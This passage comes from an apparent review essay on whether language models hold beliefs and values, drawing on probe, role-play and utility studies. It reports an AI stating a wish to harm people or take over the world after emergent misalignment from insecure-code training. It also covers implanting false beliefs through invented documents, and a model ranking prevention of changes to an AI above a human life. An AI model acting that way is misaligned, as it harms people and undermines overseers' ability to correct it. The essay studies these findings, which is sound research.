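Models can also do better by departing from Bayes's theorem. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly the results the theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on practical tasks. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world in some respects. An exact calculation would carry those errors into the answer, but a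 rule of thumb may avoid some of them. So a model that departs from the theorem may still have an opinion, even a fairly good one.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested more basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, and that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. It reports that a model's probabilities frequently broke these rules when they were gathered from separate conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. We would expect this if an instance or a thread has the beliefs and the model as a whole doesn't. However, a model that has already given a 70% chance of rain can read its own answer and subtract to get 30% for a dry day. Its coherence may then come from arithmetic, although people keep their opinions consistent in this way too.

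These inconsistencies also seem to shrink as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models followed the theorem more closely. People also break the rules of probability, so following them cannot be a strict requirement for belief.

### When a decision reveals more than the report

Testing whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states is harder when nobody knows what the model wants. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease may or may not order a test, depending on how much she minds missing a case. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that require no assumptions about what the model wants.

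One test checks whether the probability a model states includes all the relevant information it has picked up. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If patients like the one it diagnosed have the disease more often than patients like the other, its decisions must reflect information that the 30% left out. The other test checks whether the model's decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, a nearly rational agent that held the stated beliefs could have behaved the same way.

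They applied the tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four kinds of medical diagnosis. Every model failed the first test on every task, but mostly by a small margin. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Only one of the sixteen combinations of model and task clearly failed the second test. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out a little of the information reflected in their decisions. This is a reason not to take their reports at face value, but it is little evidence against their having beliefs, since a person's report can leave things out too.

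Some mismatches may come from desires rather than beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering questions they were unsure about, even when the instructions set a heavy penalty for mistakes. The models may not have used these estimates, or they may have wanted to answer more than they wanted to avoid the penalty. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences when a user had specified different ones. But an interpretationist can explain a mismatch by a desire only if that desire also predicts what the model does next.

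Small models often make the wrong decision even when the instructions determine which one is best. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. Models with 2 to 12 billion parameters often made decisions that were inconsistent with the probability they had just stated. They also stated different probabilities once the researchers mentioned costs, although the evidence about the student was the same. Under Friedman and Duede's distinction between belief and acceptance, probabilities that vary with the stakes look more like acceptance.

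Fine-tuning made the small models much more coherent, often on unfamiliar subjects too. Each training example took a probability the model had already given and showed which action followed from it. So the training taught the models to act on the opinions they had already expressed about students, and didn't supply new ones.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder don't treat any single answer as the model's belief. They assume that a belief affects many answers, each of them imperfectly, as a fever affects a thermometer reading, a pulse and a person's appetite. They then ask whether one hidden number could explain all the answers. They used 500 cases on each of three subjects:

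- screening patients for chronic kidney disease, based on profiles from a US health survey;
- working out whether a certain player is the enemy in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, based on transcripts of games between AI models;
- forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, the model received 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether the patient had kidney disease. The model answered with a number, one of five ranges, or a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described equivalent choices in different ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability was at least 33.3%. A second offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost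 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case counted as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who wants the best result on average should give the same answer to all three.

The test works like this:

1. Assume that the model has one degree of belief about each case, a number z between 0 and 1.
2. Use some of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on z.
3. For a new case, infer z from only the three answers about likelihood.
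4. Use z to predict the 13 decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model decided.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the answers about likelihood.

If a model's answers had little to do with each other, z would predict them badly. For the most capable of the nine models tested, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower on both measures.

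Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, but this barely improved the predictions. A second number should have helped if one opinion governed the probabilities a model stated and an unrelated one governed its decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

This seems to conflict with what Pal and colleagues found, but either of two differences between the experiments could account for much of the conflict. The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, is much newer than GPT-4o. They also had every model reason before each answer, whereas Pal and colleagues took some of their measurements from a single token. The claim that language models are never coherent enough for belief now looks false of the best models, at least for decisions like these.

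### What a steep slope means

For decisions with a stated threshold, Smolin and Wilder use this formula:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ], where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, such as 1/3 in the kidney disease example. A positive α means the model is generally inclined to act, and a negative α means it generally holds back. The slope β measures how sharply the model's decision depends on whether z is above or below τ.

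Suppose that z = 0.6, τ = 1/3 and α = 0. Then logit z is about 0.41 and logit τ is about −0.69, a difference of 1.10. If β is 4, the right-hand side is 4.39, and the model screens the patient about 99% of the time. If β is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.55, and the model screens the patient about 63% of the time. If z is instead 0.2, which is below the threshold, the model screens the patient about 6% of the time when β is 4 and about 41% of the time when β is 0.5.

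When β is steep, we can predict almost exactly what the model will do from its degree of belief. A model with a shallow β does much the same thing whatever it supposedly believes, so ascribing the belief explains little. The strongest models came closest to deciding by a threshold. A steep slope doesn't mean that the beliefs are true, since a model that was thoroughly wrong about kidney disease could still have a β of 4 if it acted consistently on its mistakes.

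To check whether a model treats equivalent choices alike, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β separately for each prompt, then calculated the degree of belief, z, above which the model was more likely to act than not. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice described in another way. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a cautious person might do the same. These differences were largely absent in the strongest model.

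The formula above instead uses the same α and β for every description of a choice, so the researchers could estimate them from two of the three descriptions and predict decisions under the third. They did the same with the three subjects. For the best models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. An observer who had only seen such a model play Werewolf and forecast experiments could therefore infer z from some of its other answers about patients and predict which ones it would screen. Interpretationists require this kind of new prediction.

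### Where an instance's reasoning leads

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether instances of the same model share beliefs, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They used 30 cases per subject and had each model reason about each case five separate times without asking it to settle on a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 probabilities per case.

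About half of the variation among the probabilities given for the same case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. For example, one instance might suspect a Werewolf player because she was silent, while another might trust her because she defended an innocent player. The two instances would disagree despite having the same weights and reading the same transcript. The model as a whole may have a typical opinion of the player without any particular instance holding it.

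The figure measures only disagreement about a single case, not how far instances agree that one patient is at greater risk than another, so it doesn't show that half of a belief belongs to the instance and half to the model. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave all 16 prompts after each of 20 lines of reasoning. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but they usually had some predictive value even when they followed different reasoning. It seems that the model is disposed to form certain opinions and that each instance forms a particular one.

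In the experiment, answers that share a line of reasoning fit together better than answers that don't. The patient's profile can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever line of reasoning the model takes. This also weakens another explanation of the main result, that a model's answers fit together just because each one depends directly on the profile and some patients look ill to any sensible observer.

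We can't tell from the results whether the instance or the thread has the belief, because the same model always continued the reasoning. If a different model took over and gave similar probabilities and decisions, an interpretationist would have a good reason to attribute the belief to the thread. Neither of the two models was the strongest in the study, so the strongest models' lines of reasoning might diverge less.

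### Beliefs over many steps

All of these decisions were yes-or-no choices that the model made once. But most of a coding agent's work requires it to keep track of where many files are, revise its view when a test fails, and act on the new view an hour later.

Evidence from longer tasks is mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best candidate over several rounds. The beliefs they expressed in their reasoning agreed well with their choices, although the models overreacted to the first results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured models' beliefs during games, using both what they said and their internal states. Early on, the internal beliefs followed Bayes's theorem much more closely than the stated ones, but both got worse as the games went on.

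Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a maze described in text, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves which squares it preferred. They then calculated how much worse each move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences. The average shortfall was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The probes recovered its position less accurately after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the maze. These figures are rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new positions even after it had reasoned.

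In three of the failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. The model resembles Schwitzgebel's Ben, who would tell anyone that the bridge is closed but drives to it anyway. A dispositionalist could say that the model was in between believing and not believing that the wall was there.

### A sceptic who accepts every number

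Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", but has barely begun to state a finding when the audience interrupts and time runs out. Some readers agreed with the audience. One wrote that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness that computers lack and encourages people to see a chatbot as a person. Measuring coherence couldn't answer that objection, because it is about what the word means and how people will understand it.

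Another reader compared the research to a 1987 study by the economist John Rust, who used Harold Zurcher's decisions to work out how he chose when to replace bus engines. Rust didn't need to talk to Zurcher or, the reader argued, even to know that he was human. But we take it for granted that a person has beliefs, so a study like Rust's only has to find out which ones, whereas with a language model the question is whether it has any.

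A sceptic can also object without disputing what "belief" means. Suppose a spreadsheet calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and blood pressure, and recommends screening if the risk is above a threshold. Its decisions would fit its probabilities perfectly, and its β would be as steep as possible, yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet can't play Werewolf or understand a bet described in ordinary English. But that implies that coherence isn't enough for belief, and that the range of things a system is coherent about also matters. Three subjects are a start, but a person has opinions on far more.

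A representationalist would want to know what produces the coherence. The network may have an internal state that corresponds to z and affects all 16 answers, or it may work out each answer separately from the patient's profile. Smolin and Wilder didn't look inside the models, but they suggest that researchers who do can use behavioural results like theirs to decide what to look for. For example, researchers could use a probe to look for a state that rises and falls with z. If changing that state altered the model's stated probabilities, bets and screening decisions together, an interpretationist and a representationalist would have the same evidence for the belief.

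## Whether playing a character changes what the network represents as true

If researchers can read what a network represents as true, they can check whether it changes when the model plays a character who believes otherwise. Suppose the Darwin character says that the aether carries light, but the network's activations still represent the claim as false and still influence what the model does. Then something in the system has an opinion that Darwin lacks, and the network is the obvious candidate. If the activations represent the claim as true whenever the character asserts it, there is less reason to think the network has opinions of its own. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite results.

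### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues used historical characters because we know roughly what such people believed. Ten of their fifteen characters were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as the one about the aether. It also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since all the statements are false, their truth can't explain any difference in how the network treats the two sets.

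The researchers turned Llama 3.3 70B into each character in four ways:

- a system prompt like the one for Darwin;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which never gave the person's name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- character training, in which the model learned from answers that fitted a short description of the character's outlook, and then from the character's reflections on itself.

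For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour.

In tests of whether the model had taken on a character, it identified itself as that character every time with a system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning, but only about half the time with the 32 biographical answers.

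They then measured what the model represented as true with a truth probe, and put the results on a common scale:

score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the probe's raw output for a statement, and F and T are its average outputs for false and true statements. A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If F were −2 and T were 2, a rise in s from −2 to −1.8 would raise the score by 0.05.

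There were also two behavioural tests. In one, the researchers wrote a claim into the conversation as though the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. These were the results for the three kinds of training:

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
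|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The misaligned model never played a historical character, so the researchers tested it on other statements. Its shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them. Its two behavioural figures cover thirteen groups of statements, including harmless ones such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". For the harmless factual groups, the probe score hardly moved (+0.01), but the model still often defended the falsehoods. Its defence of false statements therefore seems to come partly from a habit of standing by whatever it has said, without any change in what it represents as true.

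Character training raised the scores of claims the person would have believed, relative to claims the person would have rejected, by 0.12 at layer 30 and 0.20 at layer 56. The layer 56 figure is safer to rely on, because a probe trained on plain text no longer separated true statements from false ones at layers 24 to 30 once the statements appeared in chat format.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and misalignment. Models fine-tuned to be Ada Lovelace defended her false beliefs at most 10% of the time, while misaligned models trained on the same number of examples defended their falsehoods 33% to 49% of the time.

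### Whether Darwin believes in the aether

The fine-tuned Darwin usually gave way when challenged. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, he says that the aether pervades all of space, is told that many experts disagree, and answers, "I confess I am no physicist". Giving way shows little by itself, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest, and a sincere Darwin might also have deferred to experts on light.

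Fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the true claims they would have believed, 14% of the false claims they would have believed, and 0.5% of the false claims they would have rejected. A sincere person in 1882 can't know which of his beliefs will turn out to be false. Some of the true ones may have had better support even then, but it would be surprising if that alone made him defend them more than four times as often. The simplest explanation is that the model was using modern knowledge while it spoke as Darwin.

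The probe results support the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, false claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true then and now. A second probe distinguished claims a character would have believed from claims the character would have rejected with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the network represents what is true separately from what the character would accept, as we would expect of an actor.

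This answers the Darwin puzzle fairly well when a prompt or light fine-tuning creates the character. If anything believes in the aether, it is the Darwin character. The network represents the claim as doubtful at best, and the model seldom stands by it. An interpretationist can add that we can predict when Darwin will back down if we assume the model knows modern physics and is playing a part, but not if we assume it believes what people believed in 1882.

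Asking the model to stop playing the character would have been a worse test. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues told models in character to step out of any role and say who they were, and some still answered "I am Lord Voldemort". With GPT-4.1, a two-sentence system prompt made the identity at least as persistent as fine-tuning did. A model can therefore still claim to be a character without holding that character's view of the world.

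The role does have some effect inside the network. For all fifteen characters, a system prompt lowered the probe's raw output for every kind of statement, but least for the character's own false beliefs. Much of the effect may have little to do with the particular person. With 32 biographical answers, the gap between the character's false beliefs and other false statements was 0.88 in the probe's raw units, and still 0.67 when the answers came from other people's lives.

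The evidence that the network uses its representation of truth is also limited. The fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of claims with a low probe score (one standard deviation below average) and 27% of those with a high one. The scores are therefore related to what the characters defend, but only loosely, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations would change Darwin's replies.

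Character training makes it harder to say whether the model's beliefs have changed. A model trained to play Darwin usually defends the existence of the aether and reasons from it, and it denies modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. But its probe scores shift only partway. Like Schwitzgebel's Ben, the model has many of the dispositions of a believer but lacks others.

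### Conversations in which the answers flip

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They put yes-or-no questions to Gemma 3 27B, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For any set of questions, they then calculated

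margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's output, a⁺ is the right answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. The margin is positive when right answers score higher overall, and negative when wrong answers do.

The researchers first ran a control in which a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After two examples, the probe's margin on general questions became negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the required answer instead of the true one, so the researchers fitted a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together.

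The new probe still flipped during longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin on questions about its topic was negative, while the margin on general questions had changed little. The accuracy of the model's answers about chakras also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra case is clearer because people disagree about which answers about consciousness are right.

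Gemma hadn't written either conversation. The researchers replayed a script as though the model had said its lines, but they got similar results when Gemma wrote its own lines in the conversation about consciousness. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's output switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers added a single exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin moved much of the way back toward its original value but stayed negative.

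Stories openly framed as fiction had far less effect than the conversations. After the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, there was almost no change on questions about its subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name caused a somewhat larger shift.

Since the weights stayed the same, a new conversation would begin with the original answers. The flips are therefore compatible with an instance having beliefs and changing its mind. But the scripted argument is hard to explain this way, because nobody sincerely changes their mind every time the other side speaks. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed. If they are right, their probe measured what counts as true for whoever is speaking. The experiment then removes some evidence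 that the network itself has beliefs, but it doesn't rule out that the network represents the truth in some other way.

Some changes of this kind may not be role-play. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) assigned models no characters and had them debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with other models. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 55% of cases and the action it would choose in 41%. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27% of political questions after only reading texts. Believers should sometimes change their minds when they hear arguments, so these shifts alone don't count against belief. The study didn't examine the models' internal representations, and many of its questions have no agreed answer that researchers could use to check a probe.

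### Facts that researchers implant

If a probe's reading can flip within a single conversation, a high probe score isn't enough to establish that a model believes a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a stricter standard called belief depth. A model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny, and represents it the way it represents things it really knows.

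They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They used three methods:

- choosing the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible;
- editing the parts of the network that seem to store a fact;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

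Researchers tested whether the model used the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The prompted and fine-tuned models both used that temperature in tasks like these, but direct editing mostly failed.

The prompted and fine-tuned models responded differently when challenged. In one test, another model argued against the claim for four turns. In a separate test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a fine-tuned Qwen model, even when the instructions told it to look for contradictions.

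Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompting from fine-tuning. In both cases it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. The evidence from the chakra conversation also consists of a probe reading and the model's immediate answers, so it may have the same limitation. A model that had come to believe in chakras should defend them against a determined critic, but one round of self-criticism undid much of the change. In this respect it looks more like the prompted model than the fine-tuned one.

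Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five false claims about slightly earlier events. However, a probe may catch a falsehood even if the model believes it. The probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

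### How both results can be right

The two experiments from 2026 tested different kinds of statement. The Darwin prompt didn't mention the aether, and the questions about his life contained no argument for it, whereas the other conversation was about chakras throughout. Gemma's representations of matters that the conversation hadn't touched stayed much the same, as Llama's did. Gemma was also less sure about chakras to begin with, since it answered only 78% of the questions about them correctly before the conversation started.

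This would also explain why prompting changed the probe's readings for Slocum and colleagues but hardly changed them for Sturgeon and colleagues, who used the same model. A prompt that presents evidence for baking cakes at 450°F gives the network a reason to represent that claim as true, whereas a prompt that tells the model to be Darwin only assigns it a role. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that moving a premise along the truth direction also moved related conclusions, so when a conversation treats one claim as true, the network could come to represent related claims as true too. Some of the movement isn't reasonable, though, because irrelevant text also changed a sentence's position along that direction.

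The experiments also differed in where they read the activations. The Darwin study read them on a statement in the user's message, while the chakra study read them on the model's own answer. A network might mark a statement as false when the user makes it and still mark it as right for the character to make. This difference probably explains only a little, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

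A third difference is how far the context commits the model to the claim. By the end of the chakra conversation, the model had apparently defended chakras in its own voice for several turns. It only narrated the story about the Sun, and the probe hardly moved. The biographical answers about Darwin were also in the first person, but they committed the model to his life rather than to his physics. Asserting the claim, or something close to it, may matter more than taking on the character.

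The chakra result could also come from a probe that doesn't work in the new setting. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fiction. On Llama 3.3 70B, these probes were little better than chance at detecting answers the model had changed to please a user. A single probe trained on every kind of case, including the changed answers, did well, so the network still contained the information.

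That doesn't settle whether the network uses the information. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along the direction that worked for every subject, the model became slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones. Most directions that worked for only one subject made it slightly better. A record of the truth that the network doesn't use would fail the representationalist's test for belief.

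### An experiment that would decide

Berger and Dung point out that finding a representation of a belief inside a network doesn't show whose belief it is, because a network that plays a character well may need to represent what the character believes. To separate the two, an experiment has to give the truth some work to do that the character's opinion can't do. It could go like this:

1. Take one model and one set of false claims, such as Darwin's about the aether.
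2. Present them in three ways: with only the Darwin prompt, in a long conversation in which Darwin defends the claims, and in a novel that contains the same speeches.
3. In each case, train one probe for what is true and another for what Darwin would say, using examples in which the two differ.
4. While the model is still speaking as Darwin, give it a practical task that depends on the facts, such as setting the values in a program that simulates light crossing empty space.
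5. Change the activations along each direction, and see whether Darwin's speeches change, or the program, or both.

Suppose the truth direction controls the program but not the speeches, even after Darwin has defended the aether for an hour. The network would then be using a representation of the truth that its character doesn't share, which is about as strong a case for the network itself having beliefs as this kind of evidence could give. If the program also begins to assume an aether, and no direction can be found that still tracks the truth and affects what the model does, the belief would have to belong to the instance or to Darwin. If the program is correct after the prompt and the novel but wrong after the long conversation, the network would have beliefs of its own only on matters the conversation hadn't covered.

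## Whether values belong to the network or to its character

A network that keeps track of the truth while it plays Darwin might also keep some values of its own. A chat model's statements about its values are poor evidence, so researchers try to infer models' values from their choices.

### Scores from thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, saving a child from a terminal illness, and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Their method works like this:

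1. Ask the model which of two outcomes, x and y, it would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B".
2. Repeat the question with the options in both orders, and record how often the model picks x.
3. Do the same for many other pairs, concentrating on those that seem closely matched.
4. Give every outcome a score, called its utility, so that the scores reproduce the recorded choices as well as possible.
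5. Check whether the scores predict the model's other choices.

The scores are related to the choices by this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) is the average utility of x, and σ²(x) measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the fraction into a probability. Suppose saving the child has an average utility of 2 and getting the parrot has 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose to save the child about 84% of the time.

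No set of scores can fit a model that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. Larger models' scores also predicted their choices better, and probes could recover the scores from activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems.

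Some of the values reported in "Utility Engineering" were alarming. GPT-4o, for example, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then finding how many lives in one country were worth one in another. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of about ten, and a gap of 1.6 gives about five. A modest error in the utilities can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

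### What a change of format does

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the finding about nationality. When GPT-4o had to rate pairs of countries on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, it favoured some countries' people over others, much as before. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They also gave five models an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

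The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no preference. A manager may sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter and still favour some nationalities when two applicants are closely matched. But consistent choices when the model is forced to choose could reflect a habit rather than a value. Someone who has to pick between two tins of the same soup may always pick the one with the red label without caring about labels.

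Mazeika and colleagues found that their scores stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options, or put the questions after long records of software work. But none of these changes gave the model a reason to answer differently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead had models make the choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They tested five models on 50 outcomes and compared the results with those from asking the questions without a writing task.

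The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

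Claude may have been choosing what would suit a school essay rather than what it favours, as a ghostwriter argues for priorities they don't share. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Their results do show that we can predict little about what a model will choose in another task from a precise exchange rate measured with a bare question, though the broad ranking is much better supported.

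Some inconsistency in models' answers has little to do with values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that when researchers ran each question in an emoji-prediction task five times, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of them, although both models were stable on mathematics.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test of consistency. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A gets better. For example, a model that would rather save ten elephants than receive some sum of money should also prefer saving a hundred elephants to receiving that sum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. That gave 3,000 series of seven results for each model. A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a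 worse one.

GPT-5.4 passed the test 41.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so the larger model wasn't more consistent here. The test is strict because a single small dip in a series counts as a failure. Still, a model can have few cycles in its preferences among a fixed set of outcomes and fail to extend those preferences sensibly to new ones.

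### Whether preferences lead to action

On the account of desire used so far, favouring an outcome means being disposed to bring it about. A model that favours saving elephants should therefore work harder when its work would save some. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

The researchers first measured each model's utilities, which predicted 94.4% of its choices in new pairs. Then they asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as competition entries. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the entry won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of other models, which didn't know about the promises, judged which entry was better.

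The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They also responded to some promises. An entry written for a sponsor that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then the harmful promise shouldn't have mattered either. It seems more likely that the utility scores reflect, in large part, a disposition to answer questions about preferences, whereas an aversion to helping with harm also affects other work. That aversion is therefore a better candidate for a value than the ranking of nationalities. But the experiment doesn't rule out that it is a weak form of refusal, a habit that the word "weapon" can trigger.

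### Training on bad code

Developers also try to give the Assistant an aversion to harm. Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that such values are tied to a character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Although the training was only about code, the model then also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

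This training changed several things together, and they tend to go together in people. For example, a programmer who secretly leaves security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to wish them harm. If a network stored each value separately, the training should have affected only its programming.

Broad misalignment also seems to depend on what the training implies about the programmer. If the user in each example asks for insecure code, the model learns from essentially the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which makes the child a better actor rather than a bully.

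Researchers have found signs of such characters inside networks. Wang and colleagues studied misaligned versions of GPT-4o and found a feature they call the "toxic persona". The model became more misaligned when they strengthened this feature and less misaligned when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So the training that produced the misalignment seems to have made the Assistant more like a kind of person the network could already represent.

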